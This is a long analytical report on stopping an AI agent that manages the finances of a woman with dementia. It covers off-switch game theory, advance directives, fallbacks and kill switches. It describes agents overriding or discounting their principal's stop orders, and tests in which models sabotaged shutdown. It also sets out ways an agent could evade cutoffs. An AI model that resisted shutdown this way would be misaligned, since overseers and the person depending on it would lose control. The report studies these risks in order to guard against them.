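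The kind of mistake matters too. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lets the human's error rate differ between good and harmful actions. If Mrs A. stops good actions with probability $e_1$ and lets harmful ones through with probability $e_2$, deferring is worth $7(1-e_1) - 3e_2$. If she never touches the switch, this comes to 4, the same as acting, so the agent loses nothing by leaving the switch connected. If she catches every harmful action but also stops more than 43% of the good ones, the agent does better by ignoring her. So the agent has the strongest incentive to override people who press the switch because they are frightened or confused.

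Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the more favourable assumption that people mostly err when little is at stake. With dementia, the reverse could easily be true. Mrs A. might choose her supper without difficulty but become confused when the agent asks about her savings.

### When the agent's estimates are wrong

The agent's figures for $U$ and $e$ are only estimates, and the possibility that they are wrong favours obedience. Suppose Mrs A. errs 40% of the time. If the action is 70% likely to be good, as the agent believes, acting is worth 4 and deferring 3, so obeying her is 1 worse. If the agent has the odds backwards and the action is only 30% likely to be good, acting is worth −4 and deferring −1, so obeying her is 3 better. Obedience is therefore the better policy if there is more than a one in four chance that the agent has the odds backwards.

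An agent that allowed for the possibility that it was faulty would become less sure of itself and defer to the human without any special rule, but a faulty agent may not allow for this. In an example from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a programmer's sign error gives the agent the wrong account of its human's values in one case out of ten. In half of those cases, the agent goes on to cause a loss of 50, whatever the human tells it to do. These losses lower the average result by 2.5, and no case can yield more than 2, so the human would be better off without the agent. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help if the agent decides whether to follow it, because the faulty agent expects a large gain from carrying on. If the programmers hard-code the agent to obey, the human can secure 1 when it works and 0 when it doesn't, an average of 0.9. This holds only as long as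 the agent can't find a way around the shutdown instruction.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) begins with a result that favours disobedience. If a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences from her orders and acts on what it infers can always do better than one that follows every order, provided its model of her is correct. Its advantage eventually grows as she becomes less rational, although it also learns more slowly because her orders are noisier evidence of her preferences.

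In their simulations, however, a robot whose model left out some of the things the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. A robot whose model included things the person did not care about was more obedient than it needed to be but still did well. Mrs A.'s agent could easily have a model that leaves things out. If the model covers rent, heating and benefits but not a wish to be left alone in her own kitchen, the agent can only treat her order to stop as a mistake.

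Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot simply obey for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, while testing how well its model accounts for each order taken by itself. If the fit is poor, it goes on obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually judge when to follow orders but should for now "err on the side of obedience". Mrs A.'s agent can test its model on years of orders from before her dementia, though those orders may be little guide to things that have only begun to bother her since.

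Designers could also increase the agent's uncertainty. At even odds, acting is worth nothing and deferring is worth $5 - 10e$, so the agent would defer to anyone who is right more than half the time. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that exaggerating an agent's uncertainty makes it less useful, and Mrs A. set hers up partly to avoid having to approve every bill.

### Passing the switch to someone else

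If a social worker would err only 10% of the time, deferring to the social worker is worth 6, more than acting or deferring to Mrs A. The agent could therefore refer a doubtful stop to another person, provided that person knows enough about her affairs and is who they claim to be.

The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a woman wants an agent to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer has the old or the new operating system, and only the agent knows which system its code was written for. Matching code has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system has a payoff of -1, and new code on the old system crashes the computer, for a payoff of -5. If the agent always asks, her best policy is to approve on the new system and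 refuse on the old, for an average payoff of 1. If the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The best joint plan therefore has the agent act without asking her some of the time, even though she makes no mistakes.

Garber and colleagues also prove that an agent that knows everything its human knows gains nothing by asking, however well the human reasons. A social worker who gets a one-line alert about Mrs A. would know far less than an agent that has read her post for years. Sending the social worker the full file might not help, because in some cases giving the human more information leads the agent to defer less. If a second person is to have a real say in whether the agent stops, the agent has to follow a fixed rule to refer the decision to them, because an agent that first estimates how useful their answer would be will often decide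 not to ask.

As for the second condition, hospitals often have to decide whom to believe when somebody claims to speak for a patient. Appel (2022), in *Locating and Identifying Third-Party Decision-Makers*, collected the American state laws on this and found them inconsistent and of little practical use. He suggests that doctors check a claimant more carefully when the stakes are high, when the claimant stands to gain, and when something about the story does not fit. In one of his composite cases, a man who says he is the son of a patient with dementia wants to take him home against medical advice after the patient has lost a foot. The patient says he doesn't know him. The supposed son lives in the patient's home and may have a financial interest in the decision. The hospital can ask him for identification because nothing is urgent.

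The same approach would suit Mrs A.'s switch. The provider needs to check little when a neighbour asks it to hold one odd payment, but a great deal when a man claiming to be her nephew wants to end the agent and take over the payments himself. Appel allows staff to follow an apparent representative while they investigate, but advises against irreversible decisions during that time.

### Stopping as a right

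The arguments so far justify the switch by its results. Mrs A. might also have a right to stop an agent that acts in her name, even when stopping it is bad for her. People have this kind of right over a cleaner, whom they can dismiss because they dislike his singing, whether or not the house will be less clean.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an agent whose objective has five parts: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing its task. Nayebi weights them so that no success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. In the version with a single decision, the agent always waits for the human, however often the human is wrong.

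This obedience does not guarantee a good result. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the conditions for accepting correction and still leave its user worse off, and that another can benefit its user while violating them. To guarantee a benefit as well, he needs two assumptions from *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), called vigilance and caution. Vigilance means that the human asks for a stop whenever stopping is better for her, and caution means that shutting the agent down does no harm on average. Neither holds reliably for Mrs A., because she may not notice a fault and she can lose the benefits she lives on if the agent is shut down.

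Carey and Everitt added caution as a requirement because an agent can obey every instruction and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. A sensible user will then never ask it to shut down. Mrs A.'s agent may have become indispensable without anybody intending it, by taking on one task after another as she gave them up.

They also test whether a person is really in control by asking whether the agent would still obey if she changed her mind. An agent that works out for itself when stopping would be best for her can be right every time and still fail this test, because if she came to care mainly about being obeyed, it would go on doing what it had judged best.

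It seems right for the agent to put obeying Mrs A.'s off switch ahead of its own calculation of what is good for her, mainly because that calculation is least reliable when the agent is faulty, which is when she most needs the switch. The agent need not obey every other order. Carey and Everitt accept that designers have to limit harmful requests, and an order to send her savings to a stranger is far more dangerous than an order to do nothing. Because the agent will stop when she presses the switch, whatever takes over her rent and benefits has to be ready beforehand.

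### Her earlier wishes and her present ones

Suppose Mrs A., while she was well, recorded a wish that the agent stay on even if she later asked for it to be turned off. She now asks every evening for it to be turned off. A right to stop the agent does not settle which of these instructions to follow, because she gave both.

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, observes that we can consider a person with dementia as she is now or in the light of her whole life, and that the two views may conflict over what is good for her. He returned to the problem in *Life's Dominion* with the case of Margo, which *The Importance of Being Important* (2009) recounts. Margo has Alzheimer's disease and is plainly enjoying her life. Years earlier, while fully competent, she signed a formal document about what should happen to her if she developed the disease. Dworkin asks us to imagine that the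 document refuses life-saving treatment.

Dworkin would follow the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, which are in enjoying things, from critical interests, which concern whether a life goes well. *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* gives a casual game of golf as an example of the first kind, because someone who doesn't enjoy golf isn't making a mistake or living a worse life. People can be mistaken about their critical interests, and their lives are worse if those interests aren't met. Dworkin thinks the point of autonomy is to let people shape their lives by their own convictions. Because Margo can no longer do that, he thinks her earlier choice has an authority that her present wishes lack.

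Dworkin's argument supports keeping Mrs A.'s agent only if nothing else can pay her rent. Her wish to stay in her own flat and owe nobody money is plausibly a critical interest, but keeping a particular piece of software is only a means to that end. His view therefore supports paying the rent by whatever arrangement works.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that people sign such documents with little idea of what dementia will be like for them. She argues that many of them take life as it comes and have no overall plan that a contented old age could spoil. She would give more weight to the patient's present interests. Mrs A. made her request before the voice in the kitchen had ever frightened her, and on this view her fright is a reason to turn it off. But eviction would also harm her present interests, so Dresser's view supports paying the rent too.

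Jaworska's *Respecting the Margins of Agency* disputes two of Dworkin's premises: that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests, and that they have lost the capacity for autonomy. She argues that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, which is more than wanting them. They can hold that something matters and feel pride or shame about it, even if they need other people's help to act on it. This suggests asking Mrs A. why she wants the agent off. If she says that she has always run her own home and won't take orders from a box, she is expressing a value, probably one she has held for a long time. If she says that the noise bothers her, turning the speaker down may be enough.

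*Advance decisions in dementia* replies to Dworkin more mildly, arguing that people with dementia keep some right to autonomy in the present because it gives them a "sense of liberty". A switch that Mrs A. can see working could give her that feeling even if her rent is still paid by other means.

The three philosophers would disagree more sharply about a different request. Suppose she once asked the agent to stop her from giving money away, so that she could leave her savings to a school, but she now loves giving ten pounds to anyone who collects at the door. Dworkin would probably keep the limit in place. Dresser would probably let her give as long as she could still pay her bills. Jaworska would want to know whether the woman has come to value generosity.

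Her present wish about the kitchen speaker should prevail, because her distress is real and other arrangements can serve what she wanted earlier. The case for following her earlier wish is strongest when following her present one would permanently damage something she cared about for most of her life.

### Binding oneself in advance

In psychiatry, a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, lets a person's earlier wish prevail over a later one. A person with an episodic illness such as bipolar disorder uses it to ask in advance for treatment that she expects to refuse when she is ill. Dutch mental health law provides for such directives.

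Because these directives permit treatment by force, they need strict safeguards. A clinician confirms that the person has capacity when she signs. The directive describes the signs of an episode, the treatment she accepts and how long it may last. When an episode seems to have begun, someone other than the treating doctor checks that those signs are present, and a court can review the decision. She can change or withdraw the directive once she is well.

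These directives are easier to defend than Mrs A.'s request. Someone who has had several manic episodes knows what she is agreeing to, which largely answers Dresser's objection about ignorance. She can also say, once the episode ends, whether the doctors were right to override her. Mrs A. had never had dementia when she made her request, and she will not recover from it to say whether overriding her was right.

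Unlike a hospital, the provider also profits from a subscription if the agent stays on, so a self-binding request for an agent should never be a box to tick during sign-up. Somebody independent of the provider could help her write it while she has capacity. It should name the tasks that must continue, such as paying the rent and completing the benefits form, so that it does not bind her to one product. It should lapse if the provider replaces the model she knew. It should also expire after a year or two unless someone independent reviews it, since she may no longer be able to renew it herself.

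Even a careful request of this kind should not keep the speaker talking to her once she has come to fear its voice. She can commit to having her rent paid without also agreeing to keep hearing the speaker.

### A stop at a fraudster's request

Suppose Mrs A.'s agent has just refused to add a man as a payee. He phones her, says he is from her bank, and persuades her to switch the agent off by falsely telling her that it is stealing from her.

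In the off-switch game, an agent that relies on the principal's usual error rate would mistake her order to shut down for good evidence that it had done something wrong. She may normally be wrong only 10% of the time, but the caller wants her to press the switch precisely because the agent is protecting her, so her chance of error on this decision is close to 100%.

If the agent always obeys the principal, a fraudster can remove it by persuading her to switch it off, but letting it refuse whenever it suspects fraud gives it an excuse to refuse her at any time. It would be better for the agent to obey her and for the stop to be made useless to the fraudster. Switching the agent off should give nobody else any new power over her money. If the bank also refuses new payees and unusual transfers for two days after a stop, the stop brings the fraudster no closer to her savings.

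Before it switches off, the agent could tell Mrs A. one relevant fact, such as that it has just refused a payment to somebody who phoned. It should not plead with her. Carey and Everitt concede that even an agent that meets all their conditions can still influence a person's mood and preferences, and a familiar voice could probably talk Mrs A. out of almost anything. The next day, a person with no stake in the subscription would ask her again whether she wants the agent off, and it would stay off if she does.

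A paid carer who has been taking cash is harder to deal with than a caller, because she can stand beside Mrs A. during both conversations. Somebody would have to visit and speak to Mrs A. alone. The delay at the bank also wouldn't help if the caller got Mrs A. to read out her card number once the agent was off. The bank's own fraud checks would then be her only protection. The agent could prevent this only by refusing to switch off, but then it would also refuse when Mrs A. had good reason to want it off.

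### An agent that judges its principal incapable

An agent might also use ordinary probability to conclude from Mrs A.'s wish to turn it off that she lacks capacity. Suppose it thinks she is equally likely to be clear-headed today, and wrong 10% of the time, or confused, and wrong half the time. It is 99% sure that what it is doing is good for her, and she presses the switch. A clear-headed Mrs A. would do so about 11% of the time and a confused one 50% of the time, so the agent now puts the chance that she is confused at 82%. If it had been only 70% sure, the figure would be 60%. The more confident the agent is that it is doing her good, the more strongly it treats her objection as evidence of confusion. If the agent that was 99% sure asked her repeatedly, and each answer were a fresh judgement, she would have to say "off" eight times in a row before it rated her more likely clear-headed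 than confused.

The arithmetic is correct, and a good doctor might reason similarly about a patient who refuses a harmless and necessary treatment. But if the agent is faulty, its 99% confidence may be part of the fault, and the calculation then leads it to treat her attempt to correct it as a reason to ignore her.

Hospitals have a weaker form of the same bias. Appel notes that a patient who refuses to have a broken hip pinned may raise more concern than one who agrees. The bias is weaker there because the patient is not deciding whether the doctors should remain his doctors. An agent that questions Mrs A.'s capacity only when she says "off" will treat her as capable whenever she agrees with it.

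The agent should have no say in whether the principal has the capacity to dismiss it. It could pass on what it has observed, including signs that she is coping well, to an assessor whom the provider neither employs nor chooses. The assessor would start from the presumption in England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 that an adult has capacity. Under that Act, an unwise decision alone does not show that she lacks capacity. The assessor should also ask whether she had capacity when she last told the agent to stay.

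Another of Appel's composite cases offers a model for the period while Mrs A. waits to be assessed. A man with dementia and kidney failure demands an end to his dialysis, and a psychiatrist finds that he lacks the capacity to refuse it. He can probably survive for days or weeks without it, so Appel would have the staff spend that time looking for somebody who can decide for him, without forcing dialysis on him. Mrs A.'s stop could likewise take effect while the assessor works, with only her rent and other essential payments continuing. If nobody has assessed her by a fixed date, her decision should stand.

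## Stopping in the middle of a task: what counts as a safe state

The agent will usually be halfway through a task when a stop order arrives. It is in a safe state if it has stopped and stopping has not put its principal in immediate danger. If the provider simply turns the agent off, Mrs A.'s rent may go unpaid. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to halt "in a safe state", and Perez lists the meaning of those words as an open question. Nobody seems to have tested safe states for agents that represent people, so the evidence in this section comes from machinery, chemical plants and insulin pumps.

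### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises from the European edition. A Category 0 stop immediately cuts the power to the moving parts. A Category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest under control, then cuts it. A Category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control, but leaves the power on.

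The right category depends on what the machine is doing. A small fan can lose power without hurting anyone. A heavy saw blade keeps spinning after it loses power, so it may be safer to keep the motor on until it has braked the blade. A robot arm holding an engine above a workbench may need power to keep holding it. One machine can have more than one kind of stop. An escalator's emergency button stops it immediately, but Perez adds that it slows down over about five feet when staff stop it for ordinary reasons.

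For an AI agent, a Category 0 stop would remove all its access at once. In Category 1, somebody closes its open tasks before removing access. In Category 2, the agent takes no further action but keeps its memory and connections, including the bank permission that Mrs A. may be unable to grant again. A thief would also want those connections, so Category 0 suits an agent that an outsider has taken over. Category 2 does less damage if the only worry is a dubious choice of energy tariff.

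Engineers also distinguish fail-safe systems, which become harmless when they stop, from fail-operational ones, which must keep some minimum function. An electric drill is fail-safe, while an aircraft's flight controls are fail-operational because they must work well enough to land. Mrs A.'s agent does tasks of both kinds. It can lose the power to add new payees without harming her, but somebody or something has to renew her benefits in spring. The agent therefore has no single safe state, and whoever stops it has to work out what each task requires.

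### Bringing a plant down in order

A refinery holds material that is hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction, and the running process keeps it under control. As Perez explains, an abrupt halt can therefore cause the release that the operators were trying to prevent, so they shut the plant down in an order that engineers worked out beforehand. If the operators do not respond to an alarm in time, a system of sensors, logic and valves takes the process to a defined safe state once a measurement crosses a threshold. Relief valves and physical containment are there in case that system also fails. In a common design, a loss of power also moves the plant towards the safe state.

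The order of steps matters when shutting down an agent. Suppose a hospital has just emailed Mrs A.'s agent a question. If the provider closes the mailbox before anyone has read the email, nobody will know that the hospital is waiting for an answer. The provider should first block outgoing actions, then read the incoming messages, then notify the people who expect an answer, and only then close the mailbox.

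Under American workplace law, when a federal court halts an operation that poses an imminent danger, its order cannot exclude the people needed to stop the operation "in a safe and orderly manner". A government order against an AI service could make the same exception. The provider would have to stop serving the public, but its staff could keep enough access to close the open tasks of people like Mrs A.

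Attackers can target the safety system itself. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the controllers that were meant to bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Any list of payments that continue after an agent is stopped would be a similar target. A thief who could add himself to Mrs A.'s list would keep receiving money after the provider had stopped her agent and believed her safe.

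### How an insulin pump falls back

Automated insulin delivery is probably the best-measured case of a machine that people depend on and that often drops out of automatic operation. A person with type 1 diabetes needs a steady background supply of insulin, called basal insulin, and extra doses at meals. In September 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first commercial "hybrid closed-loop" system. In its Auto Mode, an algorithm resets the basal dose every five minutes using readings from a glucose sensor. The user must still enter the carbohydrates in each meal.

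If the automation fails, the pump keeps delivering insulin. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* notes that all existing closed-loop systems go back to a basal rate the user set in advance. In the trial design in *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin*, the pump returns to its preprogrammed doses within 30 minutes if the sensor reading disappears or the smartphone that runs the algorithm is out of range. If the phone loses contact with the pump, a separate feature that does not need the algorithm can still suspend insulin when glucose is low, as long as the sensor works.

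An Austrian position paper, *Open-source technology in the treatment of people living with diabetes mellitus*, gives the medical reason for this design. A continuous supply of insulin reduces the risk of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by lack of insulin. But the preset rate does not adjust when glucose rises or falls, so the paper recommends frequent checks while it is in use, and an emergency plan for everyone with diabetes. The preset rate can also be wrong, since a person's needs change. Basal insulin makes up about 30% to 50% of the daily total, so a badly set rate may leave someone's glucose too high or too low for as long as the automation is off.

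### How often the 670G left automatic mode

*Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart in the Medtronic 670G* (Ozer, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of insulin in 37 adults and counted every exit from Auto Mode. There were 1,194 exits, or two to three per person per week, depending on whether the count includes the first two weeks of each seven-week treatment period.

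About 30% of the exits came after glucose had stayed above 300 mg/dL for an hour or above 250 for three hours (the usual target is 70 to 180). Another 28% came after the algorithm had delivered its maximum rate for four hours or its minimum for two and a half. In those cases the pump first ran for an hour and a half at a fixed "safe basal" rate before switching to manual mode. Users caused only 15% of the exits, and the rest have no identified cause. The pump therefore often handed back control when glucose was already badly off target. That is presumably when a person most needs to check the equipment, but also when a mistake would do the most harm.

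Nobody in this trial had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), so frequent exits from Auto Mode can be fairly harmless when the fallback is ready and the user knows what to do. But the participants were adults with well-controlled diabetes who had agreed to stay in Auto Mode at least 80% of the time, and they stayed in it about 68% of the time.

Children had more exits from automatic mode. In *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents*, the average fell from 8.4 a week in the first two weeks to 4.2 in the first three months and stayed there. A later Medtronic system, the 780G, had far fewer exits. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* reports 0.9 a week among 4,120 users, who spent 94% of the time in automatic mode.

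Many people stopped using the 670G's automation entirely. *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) followed 79 users aged 9 to 61. At least 28% had stopped using Auto Mode by three months, and 33% by twelve. Of the 26 who had stopped by the end, 16 blamed the sensor, three had trouble getting supplies and three feared low blood sugar. Some studies of young people found higher figures. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020) describes a group in which 30% had stopped using the system after six months, and Cari Berget reported in a conference abstract that 49% of her young patients had stopped using the closed loop within a year. The Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019) gives a lower figure, nearly a fifth of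 first-time users.

These people stopped using the system because it was too much work, and the exits added to that work. A provider that responds to every small suspicion by suspending Mrs A.'s agent and asking somebody to confirm its next payment could wear out the people who answer those requests. Her age may not be the problem. According to the trade news site the limbic, users aged 60 and over kept the 670G's closed loop running 85% of the time, more than any younger group, and their use held steady over a year. But these users could manage a pump, so their results are weak evidence about someone with dementia.

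### A fallback that shared a battery

On February 12, 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care released a new version of an iPhone app for its insulin pump. The app shows information from the pump and gives limited control over it. According to the FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* (2024), the app could crash repeatedly, and the phone would restart it each time. Each cycle added Bluetooth traffic between the phone and the pump, which drained the pump's battery. When the battery ran out, the pump stopped delivering insulin.

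On March 18, Tandem began a recall covering 85,863 devices in the United States. By April 15 there were 224 reported injuries and no reported deaths. That is about one report for every 380 devices, though this depends on who reports and is not a true injury rate. Users were supposed to be safe after updating the app, but in August Tandem warned that some pumps were still losing power, and it released another version on August 20. In the meantime, the company advised people to charge the pump before sleeping and always carry backup insulin delivery supplies.

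The preset basal rate could not help these users, because it ran on the same battery. Mrs A.'s fallback could fail in a similar way. When the agent stops, her reminder letters will go unread if they are sent to a mailbox that only the agent reads, and the simple program that pays her rent will stop too if it logs in through the agent's account.

### What carries over to a representative

The pump's preset rate is a good model for Mrs A.'s routine payments. She can approve a short list of payees and amounts while she has capacity, and a simple program can follow it whenever the agent stops. The list needs checking from time to time, since her rent will go up and her energy company may change. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* adds two requirements that also suit an agent: it should be possible to stop the automatic control safely for at least 15 minutes,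 for instance to replace a sensor, and the patient must be able to tell clearly whether it is running. Someone who wrongly believes that the agent is still handling her post is worse off than someone who knows it has stopped.

Much of the comparison fails, however. A pump in manual mode relies on a user who can count carbohydrates and take a reading, whereas Mrs A. has an agent because she can no longer do the equivalent. A pump user can also tell from glucose readings within hours whether the fallback is working, but a missed form may not cause visible trouble for months.

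A safe fallback is hardest to define for the hospital's question. A low, steady dose of insulin is usually better than none, but consent to treatment has no equivalent default. A fallback that answered "yes" or "no" to every treatment would be making the decision, and making it worse than almost any person would. When nobody foresaw the question, the fallback can only find a person to decide and pass on what is known.

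### Mrs A.'s unfinished tasks

Suppose it is four o'clock on a Tuesday afternoon in March. Mrs A. broke her hip on Sunday and is in hospital, too confused to discuss treatment. At noon, ward staff wrote to her agent to ask whether she would accept an operation, and they want an answer by noon tomorrow. Her £90 heating bill is also due tomorrow. The agent has filed the first half of her benefits form, but the second half, which covers her savings, is still a draft and is due by Friday. Then the provider notices that the agent has sent £400 to a company that isn't on her list, and stops the agent.

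The provider should block every new action within minutes, while keeping the agent's records and mailbox. It also has to stop the agent's credentials from working, which takes more than one command. Someone then lists the open tasks, using the mailbox and what the bank and the benefits office can see. The agent's summary is not good enough, because whatever caused the £400 payment may have affected it too.

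| Open task | If nobody acts | What to do | Whom to tell, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|
| £400 sent to an unknown company | The money may be gone for good | Reverse it, or at least hold it | The bank, within the hour |
| The ward's question about the operation | The ward waits for a reply that will never come | Hand it over | The ward, by phone, within the hour |
| £90 heating bill, due Wednesday | A late charge, and possibly trouble with her supply later | Finish it without the agent | The supplier, on Wednesday morning, to confirm the amount |
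| Benefits form, due Friday | Her benefits may lapse | Freeze the draft, then hand it over | The benefits office and a benefits adviser, by noon on Wednesday |

A clerk or a simple payment program can pay the heating bill, because the supplier can confirm what she owes and she approved the company years ago. But if the supplier's account details changed last week, the payment is no longer routine, and it would be better to ask for a few days' grace.

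The benefits form should not be submitted as it stands. The agent wrote the part about her savings while something was wrong with how it handled her money, and she is responsible for what is on the form. But holding it back is safe only until the Friday deadline. If the office won't extend that, the adviser should probably file on time with the best figures available and a note that a correction may follow, provided the office accepts corrections.

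The provider should not answer the ward's question itself. It can send the record of Mrs A.'s treatment wishes as it stood before the first suspicious action, with the date of each entry, and explain that the record is evidence of what she wanted and that the agent has no authority to consent. The provider should phone the hospital on its published number, since an email from the agent's address might look like a new decision from the agent. If the doctors have to act before anyone can speak for her, they will have to follow their own emergency rules. Finding her a longer-term representative will take more than a day.

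A nurse or a visitor should also tell Mrs A on Tuesday evening that the agent has stopped and that her heating bill will still be paid, because she is not at home to hear an announcement through the kitchen speaker. Someone should tell her again when she is less confused.

A provider can do all this for one person, but not for everyone at once. If a government order stopped 100,000 agents with three open tasks each, and 1% of those tasks needed a ten-minute phone call, the calls would take 500 hours. Under an order like the one in June 2026, which gave Anthropic 90 minutes, the provider would need more than 330 people on the phone. Deciding at the start of each task what should happen if the agent stops, and storing that instruction where the agent cannot change it, is far easier.

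### Tasks that nobody can undo

Perez gives the example of an agent that sells its principal's investments faster than she can read the confirmations. Buying them back is slow and expensive, and it may not restore what she had. Other actions stay reversible for a short time. If Mrs A.'s agent had wrongly told her landlord that she was moving out, a phone call the same afternoon might correct the mistake, but not after he had promised the flat to somebody else. Whoever sorts the tasks should therefore start with those whose effects will soon be impossible to reverse, even if others involve more money.

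Reversing a payment is also an action, and it can be a mistake. The £400 may have gone to a builder who repaired her roof. In that case, asking the bank to hold the money would do little harm, but taking it back and accusing him of fraud could lose her the only builder she trusts. The faulty agent should certainly not reverse the payment itself.

Stopping can be irreversible too. It makes sense to freeze an action that would be permanent but can wait, such as selling an investment. If waiting would have permanent results but the action can be corrected later, as with the benefits claim, somebody should finish it. The operation is harder because both treating Mrs A. and waiting may have permanent results. No setting of the agent is then a safe state, and the message "agent safely stopped" would be misleading. The doctors may be able to choose a treatment that allows more time to decide, as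 with the dialysis patient whom Appel describes, but whether they can is a medical question.

### When "let it finish" becomes a loophole

A busy agent almost always has a task open. If Mrs A.'s agent starts one task a day on average and each takes three days, it will typically have three open. If the tasks also start at random, the chance of finding none open at a given moment is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. A faulty agent that is allowed to finish what it is doing before it stops could therefore keep going for weeks without trying to avoid the stop, and for even longer if it may start new tasks to finish old ones.

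Perez describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a task and then began to shut them down, in more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could complete the task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that take priority over the user's, made most models resist more. Perez warns that such experiments are artificial and do not show how common the behaviour is in practice. In a separate test with realistic and harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time, less often than they misbehaved in most other ways. Even so, an agent allowed to decide which tasks are too important to interrupt could use that as an excuse to resist shutdown.

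Benavoli and colleagues, like Nayebi, would put the stop command above every task. Perez notes that this works only if "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state". For Mrs A., that means the agent must stop even if it hasn't paid the rent, and something outside the agent must then pay it.

People who supervise the stop may also be tempted to let the agent continue. When an aircraft's approach to the runway is unstable, the rules require the pilot to abandon the landing and try again, but Perez cites a finding that pilots do this in only about 3% of such approaches. A member of the provider's staff may be similarly tempted to let the agent finish if the benefits form needs only one more page.

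A provider can close most of the loophole by listing the open tasks at the moment of the stop and allowing no additions. For each task that must be finished, a person or a simple program would carry out a stated action, such as paying £90 to one supplier, and the permission would expire after a day or two. Sometimes nobody else can finish a task in time because only the agent has all the papers for the form. If there is no sign that an outsider controls the agent, the provider could let it complete the draft with no power to send anything, and have the adviser check every figure against the bank's records before filing.

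## Making a cutoff reliable

A provider that stops an agent by telling it to stop is relying on the part that may have failed. If a thief controls Mrs A.'s agent, or an error has distorted its aims, the agent may misread the order, and its report that it has stopped is unreliable. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests. A cutoff therefore has to work whatever the agent does. It also must not trigger by accident, because Mrs A. could lose the flat if her agent is stopped by mistake.

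The evidence on building such a cutoff consists of theorems about idealised agents and engineering proposals for agents in general. Nobody seems to have tried any of it with people who have dementia, so the figures for Mrs A. below are invented.

### The shutdown problem

Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero easily meets the first two requirements because it has no information about being shut down and no way to interfere. The problem becomes difficult with agents that have information about the button and can affect it.

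Thornley's first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to keep people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. If the agent prefers one outcome, pressed or unpressed, it will try to bring that outcome about. The theorem assumes six conditions, including that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and prefers better odds of an outcome it likes. An agent that lacked either of those two traits would be of little use. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that, under Thornley's conditions, even a well-intentioned agent will choose to prevent shutdown if it thinks it can do more good by staying on.

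Thornley's second theorem shows why the obvious remedy, an agent that doesn't care whether it is running, is hard to achieve. He imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer. Suppose it is indifferent between three facts after a short run and two after a long one. It prefers four facts to three after a short run, so it must also prefer four after a short run to two after a long one. This gives it a reason to get the shutdown button pressed. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one.

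The third theorem is about patience. Suppose Mrs A.'s agent can do 6 units of good this month and 6 next month, but would rather do 5 now if that let it do 8 later. If it also prefers carrying on to being shut down next month, then

$$\langle 5, 8\rangle \succ \langle 6, 6\rangle \succ \langle 6, \text{shutdown}\rangle,$$

so it will accept a worse result now for a future in which nobody presses the button. The same follows if it is indifferent between the last two. Thornley says only that this suggests a willingness to spend resources on the button, which seems the right strength of claim, because part of the gain here comes from doing 8 instead of 6. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up. Mrs A. needs a patient agent, since somebody has to start collecting papers for her benefits form weeks before it is due, but the same patience makes the agent harder to switch off.

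The theorems apply only to agents that meet all their conditions, so one approach is to build an agent that violates one of them. Thornley is exploring agents with gaps in their preferences, meaning that for some pairs of outcomes they neither prefer one nor rank the two as equal. Slightly improving one outcome then need not make the agent prefer it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes a similar approach, in which an agent's preferences among ordinary actions should not depend on its preferences about shutdown, or the reverse. Thornley is doubtful about simply training agents to dislike touching the button, because nobody could be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough. In the off-switch game, an agent has a reason to leave the switch alone only while it is unsure what its principal wants.

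A provider can't wait for this research to finish, but it can put Mrs A.'s agent in roughly MuZero's position by keeping the switch out of its reach. When IMDA applied its framework to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, it recommended that kill switches run on a control plane, meaning separate management software that the agent cannot tamper with. The program that watches for faults should also be separate, so that nobody depends on the agent's reports about itself. Even with these separations, the agent could still talk Mrs A. out of pressing the button. Thornley includes promises and threats among the ways an agent could avoid shutdown.

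### Permissions that expire

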